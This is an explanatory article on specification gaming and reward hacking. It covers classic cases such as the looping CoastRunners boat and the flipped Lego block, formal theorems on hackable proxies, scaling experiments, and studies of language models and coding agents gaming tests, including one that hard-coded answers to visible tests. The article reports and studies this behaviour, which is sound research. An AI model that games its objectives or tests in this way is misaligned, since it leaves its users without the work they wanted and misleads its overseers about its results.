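# Specification gaming in autonomous systems given objectives and constraints

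## What it means to give a machine a goal and limits

Specification gaming is behaviour in which an automated system meets the goal and limits its designers wrote down but misses the result they wanted. Researchers have recorded it in video-game players, simulated robots and, more recently, programs built on language models. It can arise wherever people tell a machine what to achieve and leave it to work out the steps. The problem is older than computers. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing for policymakers, compares it to the principal–agent problem in economics, where the person doing a job may have different incentives from the person who ordered it. The briefing also repeats a newspaper story about a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler gave it fish for bringing in litter. The dolphin began storing rubbish in a corner of its habitat and tearing off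 small pieces, which got it more fish.

### Why engineers state results instead of steps

A programmer can direct a delivery vehicle to a depot in two ways. The first is to list the steps, such as driving 200 metres, turning left and going on to the second gate. The second is to state a result and a limit, such as reaching the depot by noon and staying off private land. A list of steps is easy to check, and the vehicle does only what is on it. But the list fails when a lorry blocks the left turn, a road floods or a police officer redirects traffic, unless the programmer wrote a branch for that case. Nobody can list every situation in advance, and Rudner and Toner count unforeseen situations among the main reasons why tasks are hard to describe to a machine. A stated result covers cases nobody imagined, because the vehicle can compare whatever routes are open by the same standard. However,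 the programmer no longer chooses the steps, and so may not see them until the vehicle takes them.

The *objective* is the quantity or outcome the designers tell the system to achieve or maximise. A *constraint* is a stated limit that the system must respect while pursuing the objective. The *specification* is everything the system receives: the objective, the constraints, the actions open to it, and the sensors or judges that score it. The *intended outcome* is what the designers or users wanted, whether or not they stated it.

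Software can rarely measure the intended outcome directly, so designers pick a measurable stand-in, called a *proxy*. Suppose the depot's software logs an arrival whenever the vehicle's satellite position is within 30 metres of the gate. This is a sensible proxy for "the parcels are at the depot", but the software would also log an arrival if the vehicle stopped in the car park across the canal, 25 metres from the gate.

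A *policy* is the rule, programmed or learned, by which a system chooses an action in each situation. It is usually written as a function $\pi: S \to \Delta(A)$, which assigns to every state in the set $S$ a probability for each action in the set $A$. An *optimiser* is any process that searches for the policy or plan that scores highest on the objective. Examples include a route planner that compares a thousand routes and a training procedure that adjusts a neural network over millions of trials. If the canal car park saves four minutes, a thorough optimiser working on arrival time will choose it without any malfunction in the search.

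"Specification" has a wide meaning because a designer who inspects only the score will miss gaps in the environment. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine-learning research, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) divide exploits into two overlapping groups. In the first, the scoring is flawed, and the repair is a new score. In the second, the scoring may be reasonable, but the environment contains a bug or lacks a rule that everyone took for granted, and the repair is to patch the environment. Dharna, Lu and colleagues concede that the boundary is fuzzy, because the score and the environment define the task together.

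### Reinforcement learning and the boat race

Many of the best-known cases come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. The program being trained, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Dharna and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Over many attempts, training changes the agent's policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$, where R is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This expression reflects the designers' intentions only to the extent that they built them into R and the environment that produces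 the states.

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about an agent the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games.

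The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared shortly after being knocked over. It steered in a large circle and timed its movement to hit each target just as it came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, and it never finished the race. Even after any penalties for the fires and collisions, its score was on average 20 percent higher than human players achieved, and higher than any boat could reach by completing the course normally.

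The agent learned to circle because of theEXACT combination of the scoring rules and the course layout. The rules gave points for hitting targets along a racecourse, and someone reading them would have had no reason to object. But the targets reappeared after being hit, and the lagoon gave the boat room to turn around between them. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out a little differently or if there had been no lagoon.

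### One search, welcome and unwelcome results

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from the AI company DeepMind, gives the usual definition: behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its main example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of picking the block up and placing it, which is hard, the agent flipped it over so that the bottom face was on top. To prevent this, the designers would have had to add two conditions that are obvious in hindsight: the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block.

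Krakovna and colleagues observe that whether the flip counts as a failure depends on the designer's aim. It is a failure if the designer wants stacked blocks, but a success if the designer is using the task only to find out which learning algorithm gets the most reward.

Their other example is a success. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played the champion Lee Sedol, and on move 37 of the second game it played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. Convention allows that move only on the third or fourth line, and Go players learn from childhood to avoid playing it on the fifth. David Silver, one of the program's creators, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that players were so shocked they suspected the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and players have since adopted such ideas.

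Move 37 and the flipped block both arose because an optimiser tried options that no person had suggested and kept the ones that scored well. In Go, the score (who wins) is what the designers care about, so an unexpected way to score well is also a success. In the Lego task, the agent could score well without doing what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place both behaviours on one spectrum and say that they know of no objective way to tell them apart. Judging them requires comparing the result with the designers' intention, which is what the specification failed to capture.

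Better algorithms can make specification gaming worse. A weak algorithm may never discover an intricate exploit, and so may settle for something close to what the designer meant. A stronger one, given the same slightly wrong specification, may find the exploit. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that stating the task correctly can matter more as algorithms improve. Making the search less inventive would prevent exploits such as flipping a block to earn the reward for stacking it, but it would also rule out some good solutions that designers did not foresee, such as AlphaGo's move 37.

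### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Dharna and colleagues treat "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reserves "reward hacking" for cases where optimisation raises the measured reward but makes the true result worse. The term is more useful if it means specification gaming in which a system trained by trial and error exploits the reward it trains on. The boat is then a case of both. The depot vehicle that stops across the canal is gaming its specification, but if an ordinary route planner chose the stop, it isn't reward hacking, because the planner wasn't trained on a reward. Both terms suggest cheating, which the facts often do not support. The boat's agent, for example, had no information that anyone wanted it to finish.

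Goodhart's law is a claim about measures in general. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data tends to break down when people start using it to control something. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits the later, more familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

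In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) note that a student's exam marks normally track what the student knows, but that a strong enough incentive to score well leads to strategies such as cheating, which raise the mark without adding knowledge. They use "Goodharting" for a pattern in which optimising the proxy first improves the true result and then, past some point, damages it. They treat this as one form of reward gaming. An agent that flips the block from the start, and never gets any nearer to stacking, has gamed its reward without the early improvement. Goodhart's law therefore helps to explain why specification gaming happens, but it is not another name for it.

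### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a *Science* article adapted from a December 1959 lecture. He began with machines that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He expected militaries to use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Since nobody could train such a machine on real wars, its makers would have to train it on a war game. If the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted, he wrote, the machine might well win on points at the cost of national survival. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

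Wiener said that if a machine's action is too fast and irrevocable for anyone to intervene before it is complete, we had better be quite sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". People often quote this warning without the condition about intervention. An off switch alone does not ensure that people can intervene, because the operator must also find out in time that it is needed. Wiener thought that this might not happen if the machine worked through data faster than people could follow.

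### Three questions for an incident

When a real machine does something unwanted, people tend to explain it with whichever explanation is in fashion. Three questions help to sort these incidents: whether the behaviour met the stated specification, whether it missed the intended outcome, and whether the system's own search, in training or in planning, led to it. In specification gaming the answer to all three is yes, as it is for the boat race. The first two questions follow Rudner and Toner's distinction between the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer builds in) and the revealed specification (what the system then does). The third concerns the cause of the behaviour, which comparing those specifications does not establish. The depot vehicle can illustrate each kind of incident.

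| Kind of incident | Example | Specification met? | Intended outcome missed? | System's own search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The planner picks the car park across the canal because it logs an earlier arrival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malfunction | The brakes seize halfway | No | Yes | No |
| Misperception | In fog the camera misses a "private road" sign | No | Yes | No |
| Deliberate human setting | The operator sets the vehicle to drive above the speed limit, and it does | Yes | Not for the operator | No |
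| Outside manipulation | Someone broadcasts a false satellite signal and the vehicle stops in a field | Only on the false reading | Yes | No |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Lorries led the way to the depot in every trial, and the vehicle has learned to follow lorries | No | Yes | Yes, but training settled on a different goal |

The last row, goal misgeneralisation, is the one most easily confused with gaming. Here a system learns the wrong goal from a correct specification. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded only for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, steering skilfully past obstacles while its reward fell further and further below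 zero. The boat, by contrast, scored very well on the only measure it was given. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which they class as a loss of competence. A system can also be trained on a flawed objective and then generalise it wrongly in use, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes.

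Misperception is harder to separate from gaming than it looks in the table, because the sensors are part of the specification. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was rewarded when people watching on video judged that it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to hold it. The judges misperceived the scene, but this was gaming because training had selected the behaviour for misleading them. A route planner can similarly come to exploit errors in its map without anyone noticing. If the map wrongly marks a few farm tracks as public, and the planner searches thousands of routes for the fastest, it will tend to pick the tracks where the error gives it a faster route. The useful check is whether the system would have done the same thing if the reading had been right.

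Rudner and Toner point out that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent. If an operator deliberately sets a vehicle to speed and it does, the specification has not failed, though other people may have good reason to object. A configuration file, and perhaps an email, can show that the operator intended the speeding. Showing that a system's own search produced an unwanted action requires a record of what the system was optimising and some sign that the action scored better than the alternatives. OpenAI had both for the boat because it ran the training and could read the score, but an investigator who arrives after a crash may have neither.

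## Why optimising a flawed objective can make results worse

The CoastRunners score looked like a fair measure of racing until an agent tried to maximise it. Many proxies fail this way, even when nobody has been careless and the software has no bugs.

Designers choose a proxy by looking at situations they know, where it rises with the outcome they want, often because the same things improve both. A delivery firm may notice that its quickest rounds are also its best, since a well-planned route saves time and leaves the driver less hurried. An optimiser compares policies by the proxy alone. Its early gains tend to come from removing waste, which also improves the outcome. Once the waste is gone, the only way to raise the score is to sacrifice something the score doesn't measure. The optimiser keeps any policy that does this, because it scores higher, and so moves into situations the designers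 didn't consider when they chose the proxy.

### Speed and care

An invented example puts numbers on this. Suppose a delivery operation has 10 units of effort to divide between speed and care, and its true value to the owner is

$$V = \ln(\text{speed}) + \ln(\text{care}).$$

Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of speed or care adds less than the one before, and having almost none of either is ruinous. The owner gives the optimiser an objective that counts only speed. The operation starts at speed 2 and care 5, with 3 units unused.

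| Stage | Speed (the objective) | Care | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 5 | 2.30 |
| Spare units all go to speed | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| Three units move from care to speed | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| Almost no care remains | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

The objective rises at every stage, so someone watching only that number would see steady progress. The true value peaks at the best available split, 5 and 5, and then falls, slowly at first. It drops by 0.45 as speed rises from 5 to 8, and by another 2.78 as speed rises from 8 to 9.9. It falls below its starting level only when speed passes about 8.87.

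Counting speed was sensible at the start. At speed 2 and care 5, a small increase in speed was worth two and a half times as much as the same increase in care. At 5 and 5 the two increases were worth the same, and at 8 and 2 the increase in care was worth four times as much. The objective stayed fixed while the relative worth of speed and care reversed. A tester who tried speeds from 2 to 5, with care left at 5, would have ranked them in the same order by the objective as by the true value.

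The early improvement also depends on the optimiser using the spare units first, and nothing in the objective makes it do so. It could reach speed 5 by cutting care to 2 and leaving the 3 units idle. The objective would rise by the same amount, but the true value would stay at 2.30.

### The theorem on omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a person's utility depends on L attributes of the world, and is continuous and strictly increasing in each. Because resources are limited, a state s is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, $b_i$. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and maximises it over the feasible states. Nobody changes the proxy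 or stops the robot.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that the final state may not even be bad. Their second theorem identifies when it is bad. For each utility level u, consider the set of feasible states with utility of at least u. If all these sets are compact (closed and bounded) and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person with utility of u or less, however low u is. If any of the sets is not compact, this guarantee fails. Loosely, compactness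 means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are the usual reason for this, although their proof also needs some technical conditions on how utilities and costs add up.

The speed-and-care example fits the model if both attributes are measured on a logarithmic scale, so that they can fall without limit. As care approaches zero, the value also falls without limit. The provision about how far an omitted attribute can fall matters here, because if something kept care from dropping below 4, the optimiser would stop at speed 6 with a value of 3.18, which is better than the start.

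Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Total utility is the sum of four attributes its designers care about: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. A limit of 100 on the sum of the attributes' squares represents users' finite attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimises this proxy, utility rises, levels off and then falls. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each attribute, but maximising the sum of the two included attributes gives about 7.07 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. The loss is real but not catastrophic, because the omitted attributes fall only to zero. The theorem's "arbitrarily low" utility depends heavily on omitted attributes that can become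 far worse than absent.

The model also explains the early improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources when the attribute increases slightly. If the proxy counts the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the start, and the robot wastes nothing, then every increase in the proxy also increases utility within some neighbourhood of the starting state. The theorem does not give the size of that neighbourhood in a real application. The size depends on the person's full utility function, which the designers could not write down.

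An objective can include the right goal and still be flawed. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that also gives a small reward for something that is merely useful for reaching the goal. In its main example, reaching the final goal gives a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in a state that gives little reward. The agent can instead stay at the intermediate goal indefinitely and receive M/20 on average. Staying is the better policy under the proxy, so the agent never reaches the final goal.

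### Hackable and unhackable proxies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the optimiser goes all the way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop that assumption, because real training often stops at policies that are far from the best. They ask whether any improvement in the proxy could make the true result worse. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total rewards of policy π under two reward functions, one true and one a proxy. The pair is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

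$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward function is hackable if it and the true reward function rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*, and moving to a policy with a higher proxy score can never lower the true score.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen is unhackable. It sometimes scores two plans equally when one is better, but it never scores the worse plan higher. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring differences in how much the rooms are worth carries a similar risk. A proxy that gives 1 point per room is safe if the attic,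 bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the kitchen.

In these examples, each plan fixes whether the robot cleans a given room. The main theorem covers policies that can also act at random. On the set of all such stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, or if both rank all policies identically. On this set, therefore, no non-trivial proxy can be simpler than the true reward function and still be safe.

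The attic-and-bedroom proxy, which gives no credit for the kitchen, is safe when policies either clean a room or don't, but it can misrank policies that clean rooms with some probability. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.9 and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.8 and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores the first policy higher, 0.9 to 0.8, but the second has the higher true value, 1.8 to 0.9.

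The general proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum, $\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)F^{\pi}(s,a)$, where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. When every stochastic policy is available, these visit counts fill a region with volume, so a small enough step in any direction from a point inside the region stays within it. Each reward function has a direction in this region along which value increases fastest. Unless two reward functions share that direction, some small step increases value under one and decreases it under the other.

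The policies in a finite set are separate points with gaps between them. Suppose we gradually rotate the true reward function towards one that reverses some comparison between policies. Just before the first reversal, two policies tie, while every other comparison keeps its order or also becomes a tie. The reward function at that moment is a safe proxy that differs from the true one. Skalse and colleagues prove that a non-trivial proxy of this kind exists for any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by also requiring that the visit counts do not all lie on a single line.

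The theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but the one a designer has chosen may still be unsafe. Restricting attention to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not help, because that set still has volume. The same is true of almost deterministic policies that keep a small chance of acting at random, as many training methods produce.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the analysis to planners that have the right reward but a flawed model of how the world responds, such as a route planner with errors in its map. Reversals are essentially unavoidable here too when the policy set is large, and for these models there is no general guarantee of avoiding them even when the set is finite. Planning over a short enough horizon can keep the errors within a chosen tolerance.

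### What the hackability theorem leaves open

None of this proves that a practical system will game its objective. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and their definition is deliberately strict. It counts even trivial reversals and those that training would never encounter. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would have a low proxy score and a very high true value. That possibility alone makes the proxy hackable, but it is no cause for concern. The proofs also assume that the number of states is finite and that rewards depend only on the current state and action.

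*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is "clearly too restrictive", because it rejects every proxy except the true reward, up to scaling. On this view, a useful definition should distinguish proxies that were initially reasonable from reward functions that were never related to the goal.

The objection is fair, and it limits what the theorem can support. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized", although they also report that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. The theorem shows that these functions are almost certainly hackable, but the claim that they cannot be safely optimized also needs evidence that only experiments can provide, about how often a real search reaches the bad reversals and how much harm they do.

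### Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's experiments

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports an early systematic set of experiments. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxies for the true rewards in these environments. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one measure with another, and one monitored only part of the road network. The researchers trained agents on each proxy and then scored the agents by the true reward.

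Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of the neural network, by two to four orders of magnitude depending on the environment. They also varied the length of training in Riverraid, the precision of the controls in the traffic environment, and the amount of testing data available to the COVID agent. More capable agents often achieved a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, it dropped abruptly at some network size as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour, which they call a phase transition.

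The best-known example involves cars joining a motorway from a slip road. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the trained policy controls the acceleration of an automated car that has to merge. The policy receives the position and speed of its own car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The true objective includes short commutes, but the proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars, which sounds almost equivalent.

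Smaller networks learned to merge the automated car, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop it on the slip road and leave it there. The cars on the main road greatly outnumber it and don't have to brake when it doesn't merge, so the average speed is higher if it stops. For example, if 20 cars travel at 25 metres per second and one stands still, the average is 23.8; if all 21 travel at 22 after a merge, the average is 22. But the people in the stopped car never arrive, so the average commute gets much longer.

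An engineer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen both measures improve with size and could reasonably have expected this to continue. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating a trend is not enough to establish safety.

The well-known traffic case is unusual, however. The merging task with average speed as its proxy was the only one where Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the proxy and the true reward. In most of the environments the correlation was strongly positive, and agents still gamed some of those proxies. The traffic case is therefore a poor example of a good proxy failing under strong optimisation. The COVID task is a better one. Its proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and the larger network imposed them earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the public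 would have faced strict rules while seeing few signs of illness.

Some of the results also depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the diabetes task, the proxy was the patient's medical risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall. A doctor might still reasonably judge that the larger networks treated the patient better.

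For four proxies, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and took the ordinary game score as the true result. Larger networks flew better, lived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints, so capability helped on both measures. (A few agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting anything.)

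The type of flaw may also matter. The true reward fell for one of the four proxies with wrong weights and for three of the four that used a different measure. Nine proxies are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is consistent with the omitted-attributes theorem, in which the problem comes from attributes the proxy leaves out entirely.

### Whether stronger systems game more

Pan and colleagues expected that, without countermeasures, reward hacking would become more pronounced as systems grew. Later results on language models are mixed.

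Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found that models gamed their tasks more often after reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning that typically rewards correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. They compared four pairs of models, each made up of a model before and after this training. Across eight test settings, the rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms. The smallest rise was in a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate the output of reasoning models. The average rise was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent elsewhere, which suggests that the models carried over habits from the problems they had trained on. None of the pairs came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

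Some of this increase simply reflects ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that models without reasoning training had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings, so they never reached the point where gaming was possible. Giving a trained model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting where the effect reversed. Two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning.

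*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of published experiments, judges that a 2025 study of reasoning models by Bondarenko and colleagues measured specification gaming reasonably well. But it gives the study only cautionary ratings for how fully its tasks cover the behaviour and how far its findings apply to other settings.

Two other studies from 2026 suggest the opposite. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked features separately. A hidden set checked whether the same features worked in combination, as the written instructions required. The study measured gaming as the gap between the pass rate on the visible tests and the lower pass rate on the hidden ones. Nearly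 all agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but models with higher scores on a general-knowledge exam had smaller gaps. Even the strongest models had some gap. Letting the agents search for longer did not remove it, and in several set-ups the worst gaps grew.

A large gap does not always mean that an agent found a shortcut. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests, which is gaming on any definition. But an agent also shows a gap if it tries to build a working database and writes parts that fail when combined. Weaker models probably do this more often because they are worse programmers, so the trend that Zhao and colleagues found may partly reflect differences in programming ability.

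In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a design closer to that of Pan and colleagues, training models of different sizes directly on flawed rewards. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusing. With this reward, the share of outputs that a larger judging model classed as reward hacking fell from 42.6 percent for a model with 2 billion parameters to 18.3 percent for one with 32 billion, the opposite of the pattern in the traffic task. Reinforcement learning still harmed the 32-billion-parameter model, whose answers were worse than those it gave beforehand in 54.9 percent of comparisons. A better reward, which also checked for words from the correct answer, lowered that model's hacking rate to 11.9 percent.

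Yao and colleagues also tried a deliberately extreme reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else, so a model could not score well by answering properly. Increasing model size from 2 to 8 billion parameters made little difference under two of the three training algorithms, where hacking rates stayed at roughly 50 and 67 percent. Under the third, the rate fell from 67.2 to 45.5 percent. Greater ability seems to protect against hacking most reliably when doing the job properly also earns a good score, although the drop under the third algorithm shows that this is not the whole explanation.

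Task difficulty complicates comparisons between weaker and stronger models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) placed deliberate loopholes in three puzzles (Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the sliding 15-puzzle) and raised the difficulty in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses or adding disks. For most of the five models tested, the rate of hacking rose with each step. A fixed task is harder for a weak model than for a strong one, so the strong model can seem less prone to hacking merely because it needs the loophole less. Developers tend to give stronger models harder tasks, and this advantage may then disappear. A team that switches to a better model therefore cannot be confident that its old test results still apply. The new model may properly complete tasks that the old one gamed, and it may game others in which the old one never got far enough to find the loophole.

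## How constraints are met without doing their job

An owner who suspects that an objective leaves something out usually adds a limit. In the speed-and-care example, a minimum level of care would have prevented the worst of the loss. But a limit is also part of the specification, and an optimiser can comply with a badly stated limit as literally as it pursues a badly stated objective.

### Limits and prices

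Researchers usually state the problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*. This keeps the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning and adds a cost at each step, which measures how far the agent is breaking the limit. In the form that *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives, the designer chooses a threshold d, and the agent looks for the policy π that achieves

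$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step t, and γ makes later steps count for less. For the delivery vehicle, the cost might be 1 for each second on private land, and d might be 5. A policy with an expected cost of 6 is then unacceptable, however many parcels it delivers.

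Ordinary training methods maximise a single number, so engineers often subtract the cost from the reward and maximise

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi),$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the two expected totals above and λ is a fixed positive number. The threshold d has disappeared, and λ acts as a price. The optimiser gains from another unit of cost whenever that unit brings in more than λ units of reward. If λ is 3, and cutting across a farmyard means 10 seconds of trespass but saves time worth 40 points, the vehicle will cut across.

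A limit enforced by a penalty like this is a *soft constraint*, because a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. A *hard constraint* makes the forbidden action unavailable, or makes its result unacceptable however large the gain. The threshold d is a hard constraint, but it applies only to an average.

### What a limit on an average allows

Expected cost is an average over many runs, so the optimiser can get the most reward by concentrating the allowed cost in the runs where each unit gains the most. Suppose a firm lets its vehicles use bus lanes for an average of 1 minute per trip, over 100 trips a day. At quiet times the bus lane saves nothing, but in the rush hour each minute in it saves 3 minutes. The optimiser will use all 100 minutes in the rush hour, perhaps 10 minutes on each of 10 trips, when the lane is full of buses and the vehicles delay the most people. Whoever set the limit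 probably meant to allow only brief, occasional use.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives a starker example with a budget of 25. A policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10 has an average cost of 10. This is well within the budget, even though the cost in each of those 10 episodes is four times the budget. A training method that adjusts λ according to the average cannot correct this, because it responds the same way to any two policies with the same average.

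Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe the same problem in language models and call it "safety compensation". A separate model gives each answer a harm score, and an answer counts as safe if its score is zero or less. Scores can be negative, so an especially harmless answer can offset a harmful one. If one answer scores −10 and another +5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the second answer is still unsafe. In one experiment, they started from a model whose average score was already within the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit made it no safer. Training that counted only positive scores, so that harmless answers could not offset harmful ones, reduced the number of unsafe answers.

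Designers can also limit the bad cases directly. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes limits on conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst few percent of cases. In the example with a budget of 25, the worst 10 percent of episodes average 100, so a limit of 25 on that average would rule the policy out. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends whole-episode limits for quantities such as total energy use and limits at every step for avoiding accidents. Stricter limits are harder to satisfy, and Peng and colleagues concede that finding a language model that is safe on every answer is notoriously difficult and perhaps impossible.

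### Why optimisers settle on the boundary

Suppose the owner in the speed-and-care example now requires care of at least 2, the least they would tolerate. The optimiser still counts only speed, so it moves effort out of care until care falls to that minimum and speed reaches 8. The true value is then 2.77, below the 3.22 available with speed and care both at 5.

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) call a problem *tempting* if some policy that breaks the cost limit earns more reward than the best policy that respects it. They prove that in any tempting problem, the best permitted policy has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit.

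When a policy that exceeds the limit would earn more reward, the best permitted policy uses its full allowance. If it left some unused, the agent could choose at random before each run, with a small probability of following the higher-reward policy instead. With a small enough probability, the expected cost would stay within the threshold while the expected reward rose, so the original policy could not have been the best. The result requires a set of policies that includes such mixtures. It also concerns expected cost, so a single run can land on either side of the limit, and training may stop before it reaches the best policy.

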